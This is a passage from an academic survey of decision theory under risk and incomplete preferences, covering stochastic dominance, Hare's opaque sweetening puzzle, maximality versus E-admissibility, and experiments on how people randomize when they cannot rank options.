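Tzeng and colleagues call the excluded preferences "pathological", giving zero or infinite marginal utility as examples. Leshno and Levy prefer "extreme", and say that any investor who has such preferences is not among the "most" they mean. Excluding these preferences is harmless when describing typical clients, since an adviser can ask a client who might be an exception. But as a rule about what agents may choose, the exclusion is a normative claim, and like the cap on risk aversion it needs an argument beyond evidence that all 400 subjects reject an option.

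The excluded group also includes people with ordinary reasons for caution. An even chance of losing $1 million or gaining $1 billion has a violation ratio of only 0.002 when compared with a certain $1 million, so at a limit of 0.05 the gamble almost dominates. But the loss would ruin many people, who would sensibly take the certain million. An alternative version of almost dominance avoids this result by limiting the shortfall S itself instead of its size relative to the gains. S is $1 million for this gamble and only a tenth of a life in the rescue case. But S grows with the stakes, so the same rescue with every number multiplied by a thousand has a shortfall of 100 lives, and the options may no longer be ranked under a fixed limit.

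A fixed limit on the violation ratio has the opposite problem, because it requires agents to accept some gambles with a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. With a limit of 0.05, an agent must give up saving ten people for certain to take a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 200 billion. With a smaller limit, the agent must still take the gamble if the payoff is large enough. The bounded utility function n/(n + 1,000,000) lets an agent refuse such gambles, but it fails the condition at the 0.05 limit once n, the number of people saved, can exceed about 3.4 million. Anyone who calls all the excluded preferences pathological therefore dismisses, without argument, a common way of resisting such gambles.

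A much weaker claim is enough for the rescue case. Someone who thinks lives have equal value only has to accept that an additional life shouldn't count 4,950 times as much at one point in the total as at another. That is still a moral claim, but it is much easier to defend than a general limit of 0.05.

### Letting background uncertainty set the limit

Tarsney compares the same two areas without excluding any agents. His sufficient condition for dominance under background uncertainty is that W/V exceeds what he calls the *rate*. The rate is the largest factor by which the background's probability density differs between two totals no further apart than the range of the options' payoffs.

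The two conditions look alike because the background density takes the place of marginal utility. Consider an agent who cares only about whether the total reaches some level t. This agent's utility jumps at t, which is as extreme as a utility function can be. Background uncertainty smooths the jump, so the chance of reaching t rises gradually with the option's payoff x, with a slope at x equal to the background density at t − x. This slope is the agent's effective marginal utility, so if the density never varies by more than the rate over the relevant range, neither does the effective marginal utility. The condition therefore holds for every t, as dominance requires.

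If the Laplace background has a 95 percent range of ±500 lives, its density varies by a factor of at most 400 over a payoff range of 1,000 lives. The limit is then 1/401, or about 0.0025, and the rescue case's ratio of 0.0002 is well below it. This condition is stricter than necessary, since it guarantees dominance in the rescue case only when the background's 95 percent range reaches about ±350 lives, although ±7.6 is enough.

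This implied limit also shrinks as the range of payoffs grows. For payoffs that differ by up to 10,000 lives, the same background gives a limit of roughly 10⁻²⁶. Unlike a fixed limit, the condition therefore doesn't force agents to take every long shot with a large enough prize.

The same reasoning applies to investors who are unsure what the rest of their wealth will be worth. In Leshno and Levy's example, the one-year returns on stocks and bonds differ by at most 7 percent of the sum invested, and W/V is 16.5. For someone investing $100,000, stocks dominate bonds if the value of their other wealth follows a Laplace distribution with a 95 percent range of about ±$7,500. Most people with a house or a job are at least that uncertain. But the theorem requires their other wealth to be independent of the investment, and house prices and employment often fall in the same recessions as stocks.

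## Two boxes and a hidden dollar: incomparable options are not equally good ones

Two options are not necessarily equally good just because neither dominates the other. Under the *small-improvement test*, if slightly improving one option doesn't settle the choice, the two were not equally good.

Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, borrows an illustration from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Four quarters are worth exactly as much as a dollar bill, so adding a penny to either makes it worth more than the other. But someone who finds the taste of tea neither better nor worse than the taste of coffee may still feel that way after a little sugar has improved the tea. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, apply this test of slightly improving one option to a much harder choice. Someone can save either their mother from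 a flood or their father from an avalanche, and has no preference. The government offers free grief counselling, but only to relatives of flood victims, so saving the father comes with a small benefit. The person would rather have the counselling than not, but still has no preference about whom to save.

In the rescue case, a 0.51 chance of saving 11 people dominates a 0.51 chance of saving ten. If trying for the ten and trying for the thousand were equally good, trying for the eleven would be better than trying for the thousand. But stochastic dominance doesn't rank those two attempts either, because only the attempt to save the thousand has a chance of saving 12 or more. The smaller group can grow to 999 people and the attempts will still be unranked. The larger group can grow without limit, and trying to save it will never dominate while its chance of success stays at 0.5. Dominance therefore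 leaves a very wide preferential gap between the two attempts.

### A gap or a hidden ranking

Passing the test doesn't prove that an agent has a gap in its preferences. Someone who lifts two suitcases and can't tell which is heavier still won't be able to tell after adding a sock to one, yet either one is heavier or they weigh the same. Similarly, a person torn between two careers may have a full ranking without knowing what it is.

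The ranking could also be *indeterminate*, meaning that either one career is better or they are equally good, but no fact settles which, just as no fact settles exactly how many grains make a heap. An agent with incomplete preferences, by contrast, definitely doesn't prefer either option and definitely isn't indifferent. Chang thinks that neither ignorance nor vagueness explains the tea and coffee case, and calls the relation between the two drinks *parity*.

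Completions can represent either an indeterminate ranking or incomplete preferences. Each completion is a candidate for the agent's real ranking if that ranking is indeterminate. If the preferences are incomplete, none of the completions is the real ranking, and together they only show which preferences the agent has. The small-improvement test gives the same results in both cases, but the difference matters when the agent doesn't know which prize it will get.

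### The sweetened box

In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) considered people who have no preference between two items and still have none after either is mildly sweetened. Hare's puzzle about them, *opaque sweetening*, works with any such pair, and Doody (2019) uses holidays in *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*. Suppose a contest winner has a preferential gap between a ski holiday and a beach holiday, and adding a few dollars to either wouldn't close it. The organiser tosses a fair coin to decide which voucher goes in which of two opaque boxes, then openly adds a dollar to the right-hand box. The winner may take one box.

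| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right box | Ski + $1 | Beach + $1 |
| Left box | Beach | Ski |

The case for taking the right box is that it offers better chances. Each box has an even chance of containing either holiday, and the right box also contains a dollar. The two boxes are equally likely to yield something at least as good as the plain ski holiday, and the same is true for the plain beach holiday. Only the right box can yield a holiday with a dollar, so it stochastically dominates the left box.

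Hare supports this with a simpler game, in which a single box contains one of the two holidays and the winner can take it with or without an extra dollar. Obviously the winner should take the dollar. But the two options in this game have the same prospects as the two boxes, so if only prospects matter, the winner should take the right-hand box too. Hare also argues that the dollar is a reason to take the right-hand box, while anything the winner could say for the left-hand box, such as that it might contain the ski holiday, is equally true of the right-hand one.

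Hare cautiously favours *prospectism*, which permits an option if and only if it has the highest expected utility on at least one completion of the agent's preferences. Let s and b be the utilities of the two holidays on some completion, and let the dollar add d to either. The left box has an expected utility of (s + b)/2, and the right box has (s + b)/2 + d. The right box therefore has the higher expected utility on every completion, so prospectism requires choosing it.

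Bales and colleagues point out how sensitive this verdict is to the odds. Suppose the organiser rolls a die and puts the ski voucher in the right box only on a six. The chance of containing the ski holiday is now 1/6 for the right box and 5/6 for the left, so neither dominates, and prospectism permits either. In the one-box game, the winner should take the dollar whatever the odds.

Stochastic dominance requires the winner to take the right box only if the odds are exactly even. Prospectism still requires it when the odds are slightly uneven, provided the completions don't differ too much. If every completion puts the values of the two holidays within $500 of each other, the winner must take the right box as long as its chance of containing the ski voucher is between 0.499 and 0.501. Odds are rarely so even in everyday choices, so the puzzle is more useful for testing principles than for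 guiding those choices.

### Whichever way the coin fell

If the coin landed heads, the winner is choosing between the ski holiday with a dollar and the beach holiday. If it landed tails, the choice is between the beach holiday with a dollar and the ski holiday. The winner has no preference in either case, and so can be sure, before opening either box, that the right one doesn't contain a better prize than the left.

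Bales and colleagues conclude that taking the left box is permissible. Their principle, *Competitiveness*, permits an option if, in every possible state, its outcome is no worse than those of the alternatives. Schoenfield defends a similar principle with a moral example. A donor must deliver cash to either a meals programme for the homeless or an arts programme in a poor school, and the two donations are on a par. One office is to the east and the other to the west, but the donor can't remember which is which. Going east would also let the donor give a lift to a traveller with a heavy suitcase.

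Schoenfield argues that the donor may still go west, because expected value matters only as a guide to actual value. On this view, a theory has an "expected-value fetish" if it requires the donor to go east even though the donor knows that this won't produce a better outcome.

Bales and colleagues also attack Hare's argument from reasons. They imagine that a charity puts a voucher for a suit shop in one box and a voucher for a casual clothes shop in the other, using a coin toss, and adds a dollar to the right box. If the coin landed heads, the charity also put a suit in each box. Casual clothes together with a suit would be far better than any other result, and only the left box can provide them:

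| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right box | Suit shop voucher + suit + $1 | Casual shop voucher + $1 |
| Left box | Casual shop voucher + suit | Suit shop voucher |

Listing the contents one by one would favour the right box, because it has the same chance of each voucher and of a suit as the left box, plus the dollar. This is a good objection to counting reasons separately when value depends on combinations. It doesn't affect the argument from chances, because the left box has a 0.5 chance of the best result and the right box has none, so the right box no longer dominates.

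The argument for the left box in Hare's puzzle is much weaker if the winner's ranking is indeterminate rather than incomplete. If the ski holiday is at least as good as the beach holiday, heads puts the better prize in the right box. If the beach holiday is at least as good, tails does. On this reading, one of the holidays must be at least as good as the other, so there is definitely a side of the coin on which the right box is better, even though no fact settles which side. The winner can therefore no longer be sure that the right box isn't better.

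Schoenfield doubts that this helps, since the winner would still be sure that neither prize is *determinately* better, and asks how one choice could then be determinately required. But it can be determinately true that either heads or tails favours the right box, even if it is indeterminate which one does. And on every candidate for the winner's real ranking, the winner should choose the right box.

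### Rearranging the prizes

In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) credit the philosopher Ralf Bader with emphasising that judging options state by state, as Competitiveness does, conflicts with stochastic dominance. Bader sides with dominance. The reasoning involves rearranging the prizes, as in Tarsney's argument about the coin tickets. Suppose the organiser had put the ski holiday in the left box on heads and the beach holiday there on tails. The left box would have had the same prospect, but however the coin landed, the right box would have contained the same holiday as the left plus a dollar. Dominance therefore favours the right box without requiring a comparison between the two holidays.

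Bales and colleagues can reply that this assumes what they deny, namely that only the chances matter. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, therefore look for an argument that assumes less. They use an apple and an orange, which the agent can't compare, and poison, which is worse than either in every way. They assume only that an agent doesn't care which of two equally likely states brings the apple and which the poison, and likewise for the orange and the poison. Now consider four gambles over three equally likely states:

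| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | Apple | Orange | Poison |
| Gamble 2 | Poison | Orange | Apple |
| Gamble 3 | Orange | Poison | Apple |
| Gamble 4 | Orange | Apple | Poison |

Each gamble differs from the one above it by a single swap of a fruit with the poison. Under the *sure-thing principle*, a state in which two gambles have the same outcome can't affect which is better. So the agent must be indifferent between each gamble and the next and, if its preferences are transitive, between gambles 1 and 4. Those two differ only in that the apple and the orange have changed places in states 1 and 2, so the agent can't care which fruit it gets in which of two equally likely states. By the same reasoning, the winner can't care how the left box's prizes are rearranged, so must take the right box.

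A defender of the left box can resist Francis and Gustafsson's argument only by giving up transitivity or the sure-thing principle, or by saying that it can matter which side of a fair coin brings the apple and which the poison. The sure-thing principle is the most vulnerable of the three, because some common attitudes to risk violate it. But it would be odd to reject it just to allow agents to refuse a dollar.

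### Never worse, sometimes better

The argument for the left box is that the winner would have no preference after looking inside. But agents can't always defer to their better-informed selves. Suppose someone can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet. They know that if they knew how the coin would land, they would prefer the winning bet to not betting. As Francis and Gustafsson point out, it may still be irrational to bet.

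They also show that comparing outcomes state by state can lead in a circle. In holiday terms, suppose each of these three states is equally likely:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket 1 | Ski + $1 | Beach | Ski |
| Ticket 2 | Ski | Ski + $1 | Beach |
| Ticket 3 | Beach | Ski | Ski + $1 |

Ticket 1 is better than ticket 2 in state 1 and no worse in the other states. Likewise, ticket 2 is better than ticket 3 in state 2, and ticket 3 is better than ticket 1 in state 3. Anyone who always prefers an option that is never worse and sometimes better will therefore have cyclic preferences over the tickets, even though all three have the same prospect. Cyclic preferences are open to a money pump.

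Doody rejects that rule because of such cycles, but thinks that an option of this kind must at least be permissible. To the simpler objection that prospectism is wrong because the left box is no worse, Doody replies that there is no reason in favour of taking the left box. Doody then presents a harder case, in which the winner can pay ten cents for the right box, or roll a die for free and get the left box on a one and the right box on anything else. Rolling has a 5/6 chance of giving the same holiday as paying, with ten cents more, and otherwise gives the other holiday, which is no worse. But each option has an even chance of either holiday, and paying leaves the winner with 90 cents, while rolling brings an average of about 83. If the value of small sums to the winner is proportional to their size and independent of the holidays, prospectism requires paying.

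Stochastic dominance doesn't forbid rolling, because only rolling can yield a holiday with a full dollar. But dominance faces the same problem if we add ten cents to every prize on ticket 2. Ticket 2 then dominates ticket 1, although ticket 1 is worth 90 cents more in state 1 and is no worse in the other states. Dominance forbids choosing ticket 1, while Doody's principle permits it.

Giving up dominance for this reason would be a mistake. If being better in one state and no worse in the others is a reason to choose ticket 1, it is also a reason to choose ticket 3 over ticket 1 and the original ticket 2 over ticket 3. Francis and Gustafsson suggest looking at what makes each outcome attractive. Taking the right box rather than the left means gaining snow and losing sunshine on heads, and the reverse on tails. These gains and losses cancel out, leaving only the dollar. An agent who refuses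 to count the dollar because neither prize is better overall has what they call an "overall-ranking fetish". This is a good answer to Schoenfield, because the winner cares about snow, sunshine and money, not about overall rankings for their own sake.

In *Hard Choices Made Harder*, Doody presents an impossibility result showing that no decision theory for agents with gaps in their preferences can satisfy all of a handful of independently plausible constraints, so every solution must give up at least one.

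### An argument against gaps in value

Others take puzzles of this kind as evidence that there are no gaps. Tarsney and colleagues imagine two people who will each live as an artist or a banker. Neither life is better than the other, and the two lives aren't equally good. In the *mixed* lottery, a coin flip decides who becomes the artist and who becomes the banker. In the *matching* lottery, both become artists with slightly improved lives on heads, and both become bankers on tails. The matching lottery is better for each person, because it replaces an even chance of an artist's life with an even chance of an improved one. But two improved artists, or two bankers, seem incomparable with one of each. So no outcome of the matching lottery is better than any outcome of the mixed one.

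This conflicts with *Negative Dominance*, the principle that one lottery can be better than another only if at least one of its outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. The principle is weaker than Competitiveness and allows the winner to take the dollar, since the ski holiday with a dollar is better than the ski holiday without. Tarsney and colleagues present the conflict as an argument for complete rankings, but think that someone committed to gaps in the ranking would most naturally reject Negative Dominance.

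Francis and Gustafsson give an independent reason to reject it. A job candidate can choose $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday, or a gamble with an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with five. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, which is less money and less holiday than the certain package. A candidate who values both money and days off in proportion can reasonably prefer the certain package to the gamble, even if they don't prefer it to either of the gamble's possible outcomes.

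Tarsney and colleagues note that rejecting the principle is especially natural for someone who thinks the ranking is indeterminate. If an artist's life is at least as good as a banker's, two improved artists are better than one of each. If a banker's life is better, two bankers are better than one of each. Either way, the matching lottery has an outcome that is better than any outcome of the mixed lottery, although it is indeterminate which outcome that is.

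### A better definition for incomparable outcomes

Dominance gives a sensible result for the boxes, but its usual definition fails in some other cases with incomparable outcomes. In *Fixing Stochastic Dominance*, Russell describes a writer, Inga, who wants good coffee and a relaxed atmosphere. Neither is better than the other, and having both is better than having one. She can go to either of two cafés, one of which, the Percolator, is sometimes closed.

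| | Both | Coffee only | Atmosphere only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percolator | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Quixote's | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

Each café has a 2/3 chance of an outcome at least as good as coffee only, and a 2/3 chance of one at least as good as atmosphere only. The Percolator has a better chance of offering both coffee and atmosphere, so it dominates Quixote's by the usual definition. But if finding the café closed would ruin Inga's day, while having both is only slightly better than having one, she should go to Quixote's.

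The definition fails because it uses single outcomes as thresholds. Inga also cares about getting either good coffee or a relaxed atmosphere, and Quixote's guarantees that, while the Percolator gives her only a 2/3 chance of it. Russell's first correction replaces single outcomes with *upward-closed* sets, which contain everything at least as good as any of their members. One option dominates another only if it is at least as likely to yield an outcome in the set for every such set, and more likely for at least one.

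Russell's more general definition again uses rearrangement. One option weakly dominates another if their outcomes can be paired, consistent with the probabilities of each, so that the first option's outcome is always at least as good as its partner. The dominance is strict if the second option does not also weakly dominate the first. The Percolator does not dominate Quixote's, because nothing at Quixote's is bad enough to pair with a closed café. The right box dominates the other box because each holiday with a dollar pairs with the same holiday without one. The two corrected definitions agree whenever there are finitely many outcomes, but Russell shows that in some infinite cases only the pairing definition works.

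Bader and Tarsney both repeated the claim that whenever one option dominates another, some rearrangement makes the first at least as good as the second in every state. Inga's case shows this is false for the usual definition when outcomes can be incomparable. Tarsney's argument from rearrangement therefore supports the corrected prohibition, which rules out fewer options. The old and new definitions agree when outcomes are measured in dollars or lives saved.

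### Incomparable outcomes and unranked prospects

The contest winner finds the two holidays incomparable even with full information. In the rescue case, all the outcomes are comparable with one another, and only the prospects are incomparable.

The remedies from the earlier cases work only for the second kind of gap, between prospects. Limits on risk aversion and violation ratios can't help someone choose between two known holidays, because that choice involves no risk. Background uncertainty can't help either. If one completion ranks the ski holiday higher and another ranks the beach holiday higher, the completions still disagree after the same independent amount of value is added to both holidays.

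The puzzle about the boxes doesn't arise for the rescuer. Suppose a coin toss decided which group is down the left road, and there is one extra person to save on the right. If the coin landed heads, going right offers a 0.5 chance of saving 1,001 people, and going left offers a 0.51 chance of saving 10. If it landed tails, going right offers a 0.51 chance of saving 11, and going left offers a 0.5 chance of saving 1,000. A rescuer who follows dominance alone has no preference given heads and none given tails, although going right dominates overall.

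But the number of survivors depends on whether each attempt would succeed, as well as on the coin. Once the state includes those facts, every outcome is a number, and going right saves more people in some states. This must be so whenever outcomes are fully comparable, because if going left saved at least as many people in every state, it would be at least as likely to reach any given total, and going right couldn't dominate. Competitiveness therefore doesn't permit the rescuer to go left.

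## Three undominated options: rules for picking from what remains

The rescuer has only two options. On a longer menu, an undominated option may be nobody's first choice, like the lottery with the reduced top prize in the case about stocks and funds. The following menu has a clearer example. An agent must take one of three options, which pay 0, 1 or 2:

| Option | Prospect | Chance of at least 1 | Chance of 2 | Average |
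|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 for sure | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 2 or 0 with equal chance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| C | 2 with probability 0.2, 1 with 0.5, 0 with 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

None of the three options dominates another. A is the most likely to pay at least 1, and B is the most likely to pay 2. C ranks second on both, so it is more likely than B to pay at least 1 and more likely than A to pay 2.

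As with the three-way lottery, let t be the utility of a payoff of 1, on a scale where the worst payoff has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. A has an expected utility of t, B has 0.5, and C has 0.2 + 0.5t. C is at least as good as A only if t is at most 0.4, and at least as good as B only if t is at least 0.6. No value of t meets both conditions, so no utility function makes C the best option.

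Tossing a fair coin between A and B gives a 0.75 chance of at least 1 and a 0.25 chance of 2, so the toss dominates C. Any chance of A from 0.4 to 0.6 would also give a mixture that dominates C. The fair toss has an expected utility 0.05 higher than C's whatever t is, so at least one of A and B must beat C by at least that much. More generally, on a finite menu with finitely many payoffs, an option is best under some strictly increasing utility function exactly when no random mixture of the other options dominates it.

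### Maximality and E-admissibility

*Maximality* permits every option that no other option on the menu beats. If only dominance counts as beating, maximality is the stochastic dominance theory and permits A, B and C. *E-admissibility* permits an option only if it comes first on at least one completion of the agent's preferences, so it permits A and B but not C. Hare's prospectism, from the case of the two boxes, is the same rule. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) credits E-admissibility to Levi and maximality to Walley, with Aumann's 1962 work as a forerunner of maximality.

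Walley and Levi studied agents who know their utilities but have a set of probability distributions instead of one. In the menu above, the probabilities are known and the utility function is unspecified, but the mathematics is the same. An option's expected utility is t times its chance of paying at least 1, plus (1 − t) times its chance of paying 2, so t works like an unknown probability. The stochastic dominance version of E-admissibility is the convex dominance rule mentioned earlier, which Fishburn studied in *Convex stochastic dominance with finite consequence sets* (1974).

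Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, gives an example in which a coin lands heads with a probability somewhere between 0.28 and 0.7. One option pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, another pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and a third pays 2.35 either way. The third option is maximal, meaning that no other single option has a higher average payoff at every probability in the range, but it is never best, because at each probability at least one of the other two has a higher average. Choosing the first option with probability 0.2 and the second otherwise gives an average payoff of 2.4 whichever way the coin lands. An agent that must pick one option outright and wants the highest worst-case average would still choose the 2.35.

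Troffaes takes such mixtures as a reason to prefer E-admissibility. E-admissibility and maximality always agree on menus with two options and on menus that include every random mixture. An agent that can toss a coin can usually add the mixtures itself, and once the toss between A and B is on the menu, maximality rules out C, as E-admissibility does.

A defender of C can reply that the toss always ends in A or B, and the agent prefers neither to C. The same pattern violated Negative Dominance in the case of the artists and the bankers, where one lottery was better than another without having any better outcome. The reply has some force if the agent's preferences are truly incomplete, since then no value of t is the agent's real one. But if the ranking is indeterminate, the reply fails, because every candidate for the real ranking puts A or B above C. Either way, an agent who can toss a coin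 has no good reason to take C.

One drawback of E-admissibility is that an agent can't apply it by comparing options in pairs. It permits C when the only alternative is A or the only alternative is B, but forbids C when both are available, because A is better than C for some values of t and B is better than C for the rest. As *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) points out, the rule selects a set of options directly, without first defining a preference relation between them.

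Both rules also violate *expansion consistency*, a common condition requiring that if two options are both permissible on a small menu, a larger menu can't permit one and forbid the other. Suppose we add a sure 1.01 to a menu of A and B. It dominates A but not B, so A becomes impermissible while B remains permissible. Given suitable background assumptions, expansion consistency and its counterpart for shrinking menus imply a complete and transitive ordering of the options (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*). Anyone who accepts preferential gaps must therefore expect the violation. The violation doesn't make the two rules unprincipled, since De Bock's *Archimedean Choice Functions* (2020) gives a set of axioms that uniquely characterises each.

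The two rules disagree about C only if the agent's tastes are largely unsettled. If the agent has settled that t is at least 0.45, for instance, A beats C on every remaining completion, so maximality also excludes C. If the agent is risk-averse, t is above 0.5 and only A remains.

### Getting from two options to one

Without such a restriction, an agent who follows E-admissibility still has to choose between A and B. The table shows what the agent should choose under several picking rules, both on this menu and in the rescue case.

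| Rule | A, B and C | Rescue case |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality | Any | Either |
| E-admissibility | A or B | Either |
| Toss a coin between E-admissible options | A or B by chance | Either by chance |
| Keep the default | The default, even if it is C | The attempt already under way |
| Highest expected value | A or B | The thousand |
| Satisficing | Depends on the targets | Depends on the targets |
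| One fixed completion | A if t is above 0.5, B if below | The thousand, on all but very odd completions |

Randomizing treats the remaining options evenly and spares the agent from inventing a reason to favour one of them. But an agent that draws at random from everything maximality permits can end up with a dominated prospect. Picking A, B or C with probability one third each gives about a 0.733 chance of at least 1 and a 0.233 chance of 2, and the coin toss between A and B dominates that. In the rescue case, tossing a fair coin between the attempts, rather than going for the thousand, raises the chance of saving somebody from 0.5 to 0.505 but halves the chance of saving a thousand. A later case discusses artificial agents whose training aims at random choice.

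An agent that keeps its default switches only when it has a reason to, and a preferential gap isn't a reason. This policy saves effort and prevents pointless exchanges, but it can let an accident of history decide the outcome. An agent that happens to start with C will keep it unless someone offers it the coin toss, while another agent with the same preferences that starts with A will keep A. The policy also doesn't help when the default is a bad option. A rescuer whose default is to stay at home should leave, since both rescue attempts dominate saving nobody, but the policy doesn't tell the rescuer which attempt to make.

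Applying a second criterion to the options that dominance leaves seems less arbitrary. The obvious candidate is expected value, but it makes the dominance step redundant, because a dominated option always has a lower expected value than the option that dominates it, provided that both values are finite. The two-step rule is therefore equivalent to maximizing expected value. On the menu it removes C and leaves A and B tied at 1, and in the rescue case it gives the verdict that almost everyone wants.

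The agent must then once again give up saving ten people for certain to take a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10^52. Tarsney wants to vindicate the intuition that taking such a gamble is optional, not that it is irrational. A tie-breaker that applies whenever dominance doesn't rank the options would make the gamble mandatory. Dominance would be needed only for options with infinite or undefined averages.

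*Satisficing* means taking any option that is good enough. An agent can avoid long shots this way by insisting on a reasonable chance of success. But an agent might want at least a 0.6 chance of getting something and at least a 0.1 chance of the top payoff. A fails the second target, B fails the first, and only C meets both, so the agent must take the one option that no utility function ranks first. Minimizing the largest possible regret also leads to C. A falls short of the best option by almost 0.5 if t is close to 0, and B does if t is close to 1, while C never falls short by more than 0.3. If the agent may toss a coin, the toss reduces the largest shortfall to 0.25. Hedging between possible utility functions is sensible, but C is a poor way to do it when a coin is available.

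Finally, the agent can adopt one completion and keep to it. If it fixes t at 0.55, it takes A whenever this menu comes up and makes every other choice as if it had always valued 1 at 55 percent of 2. Each of these choices is E-admissible, and the agent also keeps the same attitude to risk across choices, which E-admissibility alone doesn't require. The drawback is that the agent then uses a number it picked for no reason to make choices where much more is at stake. If it picks a completion that is roughly proportional to lives saved, it must also accept the long shots. Under a less drastic policy, each choice narrows the set of completions the agent may use later. The next case covers rules of that kind.

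### People who can't rank their options

Experiments suggest that many people randomize when a choice is hard. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) gave 80 students in Los Angeles ten pairs of lotteries, with payoffs set by the roll of a four-sided die. In three pairs, one lottery dominated the other. Three more were easy because one lottery was clearly better, though it did not dominate. One of these offered 85 tokens for sure against equal chances of 12, 14, 16 and 96. The other four were hard, such as an even chance of 10 or 90 tokens against equal chances of 32, 45, 45 and 56. The experimenters paid for only one randomly chosen round, so subjects had no reason to spread their bets across rounds.

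When repetitions of a question were far apart, 90 percent of subjects changed their answer at least once. 71 percent did so even when they faced the same question three times in a row and knew it would be repeated. Of those who changed their answers within the three repetitions in a row, 79 percent reported doing it deliberately, often to hedge or diversify. In some rounds, subjects could pay one token, worth five cents, to have a computer toss a coin for them, and 29 percent did so at least once. Expected utility theory can't explain paying for the coin, even for someone who is indifferent between the two lotteries, because the toss is never better than the better lottery.

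Subjects switched almost only on the hard pairs, and close averages don't fully explain this. At most 6 percent switched on a pair where one lottery dominated the other and had an average half a token higher, while at least 39 percent switched on a hard pair whose averages differed by more than seven tokens. People therefore respect dominance quite reliably, but they also rank many pairs that dominance leaves unranked, including all the easy ones.

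*Ranges of Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva 2023) reports a later experiment that measured how wide a range of choices people randomize over. Subjects faced a list of choices between a 50–50 gamble for $20 or nothing and a sure amount that rose from row to row, much like a choice between B and A. In each row they could take either option or set the probability of getting each. Of the 148 subjects with usable answers, 72 percent randomized in more than one row, on average for sure amounts between $5.30 and $11.90. Dominance does not rank the gamble against any sure amount between $0 and $20, so the average range covers about a third of the amounts it leaves unranked.

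If we treat that range as a real gap in preferences and assume that utility is a power of the payoff, $10 is worth between about 0.40 and 0.70 times as much as $20. On a version of the menu with prizes of $0, $10 and $20, this range is just wide enough for maximality to permit C. When subjects had to choose one option, their switching points tended to fall near the middle of the range. In rows where they had given each option at least a 40 percent chance, their forced choices lay towards the cautious end. Agranov and Ortoleva connect this with cautious completion, a way of completing preferences under which someone in doubt takes the sure amount, which would be A on the menu above.

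But randomizing may not be a sign of a gap in preferences. A person with complete preferences that violate expected utility theory may like mixtures, and someone else may toss a coin to avoid feeling responsible for a bad result. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, tried to narrow down the explanations with two urns of red and black balls. Subjects could win €15 by drawing their chosen colour from an urn whose proportions they knew or from one whose proportions they didn't. Over 21 rows, the known urn went from all red to all black, and in each row subjects could say they were indifferent and leave the choice to a fair random device.

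Someone who is really indifferent should pick that answer at most once, because the next row makes the known urn better or worse. Yet 48 percent of the 35 subjects in the main analysis picked it at least twice. When a sure €7.50 replaced the unknown urn, only 10 percent did. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019) reports further experiments in which about half of the people who showed the pattern behaved as if they had incomplete preferences and about a third as if they liked randomizing. The behaviour of the rest fitted both explanations.

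The result with the sure €7.50 seems inconsistent with the wide ranges for $20 gambles, because both experiments compared a sure sum with a gamble at known odds. Agranov and Ortoleva suggest that the wording may have put subjects off, or that subjects disliked being offered only a 50–50 mixture. If so, the size of a measured gap depends heavily on how the experimenter lets people express it.

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, let people express a gap in their preferences without randomizing. More than 1,300 subjects compared money gambles online, most of which paid according to whether a dictionary's word of the day was a verb. An algorithm estimated each subject's preferences from their answers, then chose for them in a question they never saw. Subjects could say they didn't know which gamble they preferred, and the algorithm would ignore that question. In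 the main sample, 39 percent did this at least once, but only in about 3 percent of comparisons. The share of subjects who did so was the same when the odds were known, so most of the gaps seem to come from uncertain tastes about risk, which is the kind of gap stochastic dominance leaves. With more complex and ambiguous gambles, 76 percent expressed a gap.

The same subjects also answered the questions with no way to opt out. Ninety-five percent reversed at least one strict preference they had stated when they were free not to choose. These reversals were most common on the questions where other people said they didn't know, which suggests that some reflect gaps rather than carelessness. But 95 percent is a poor estimate of how many people have gaps, because a single slip puts someone in that group.

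Other experiments let people put off the decision. Cettolin and Riedl describe one by Danan and Ziegelmeyer in which subjects postponed choices between gambles and sure amounts to a later session, even at a small cost. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), Costa-Gomes, Cueva, Gerasimou and Tejiščák compared people who could defer with people who had to choose. Most of those who deferred departed from utility maximization mainly by hesitating rather than by choosing inconsistently. A model with transitive but incomplete preferences described most of them better than standard rational choice did. But someone with complete preferences might also wait, to keep options open or to think longer.

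### What choices can reveal about a gap

An observer who sees an agent take A from the three-option menu learns almost nothing about gaps, because most of the rules in the table allow that choice. Taking C shows that the agent isn't maximizing the expectation of any increasing utility function, unless it made a mistake. But the agent might take C because it has a gap and follows maximality, because it is satisficing, or because it has complete preferences of a kind that expected utility theory excludes.

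With repeated choices, an observer can use the small-improvement test to rule out indifference. But an agent that keeps alternating between A and B after a small improvement to either could still have changing tastes or a liking for variety. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) addressed this problem for riskless choices by letting subjects select several items at once from a menu, so they could express indifference directly. One of three models with stable preferences, which could include indifference or incomparability, explained the choices of nearly 60 percent of subjects well.

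*Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) is the best attempt so far to separate gaps from a liking for mixtures. In its experiment, 218 students judged which of two shapes was larger, with a prize of 30 Canadian dollars. They could bet on the left shape, the right shape or a mix of the two. They also compared each bet with lotteries that had known chances of winning the same prize, and could report a range of chances for which they wanted a coin toss between the bet and the lottery.

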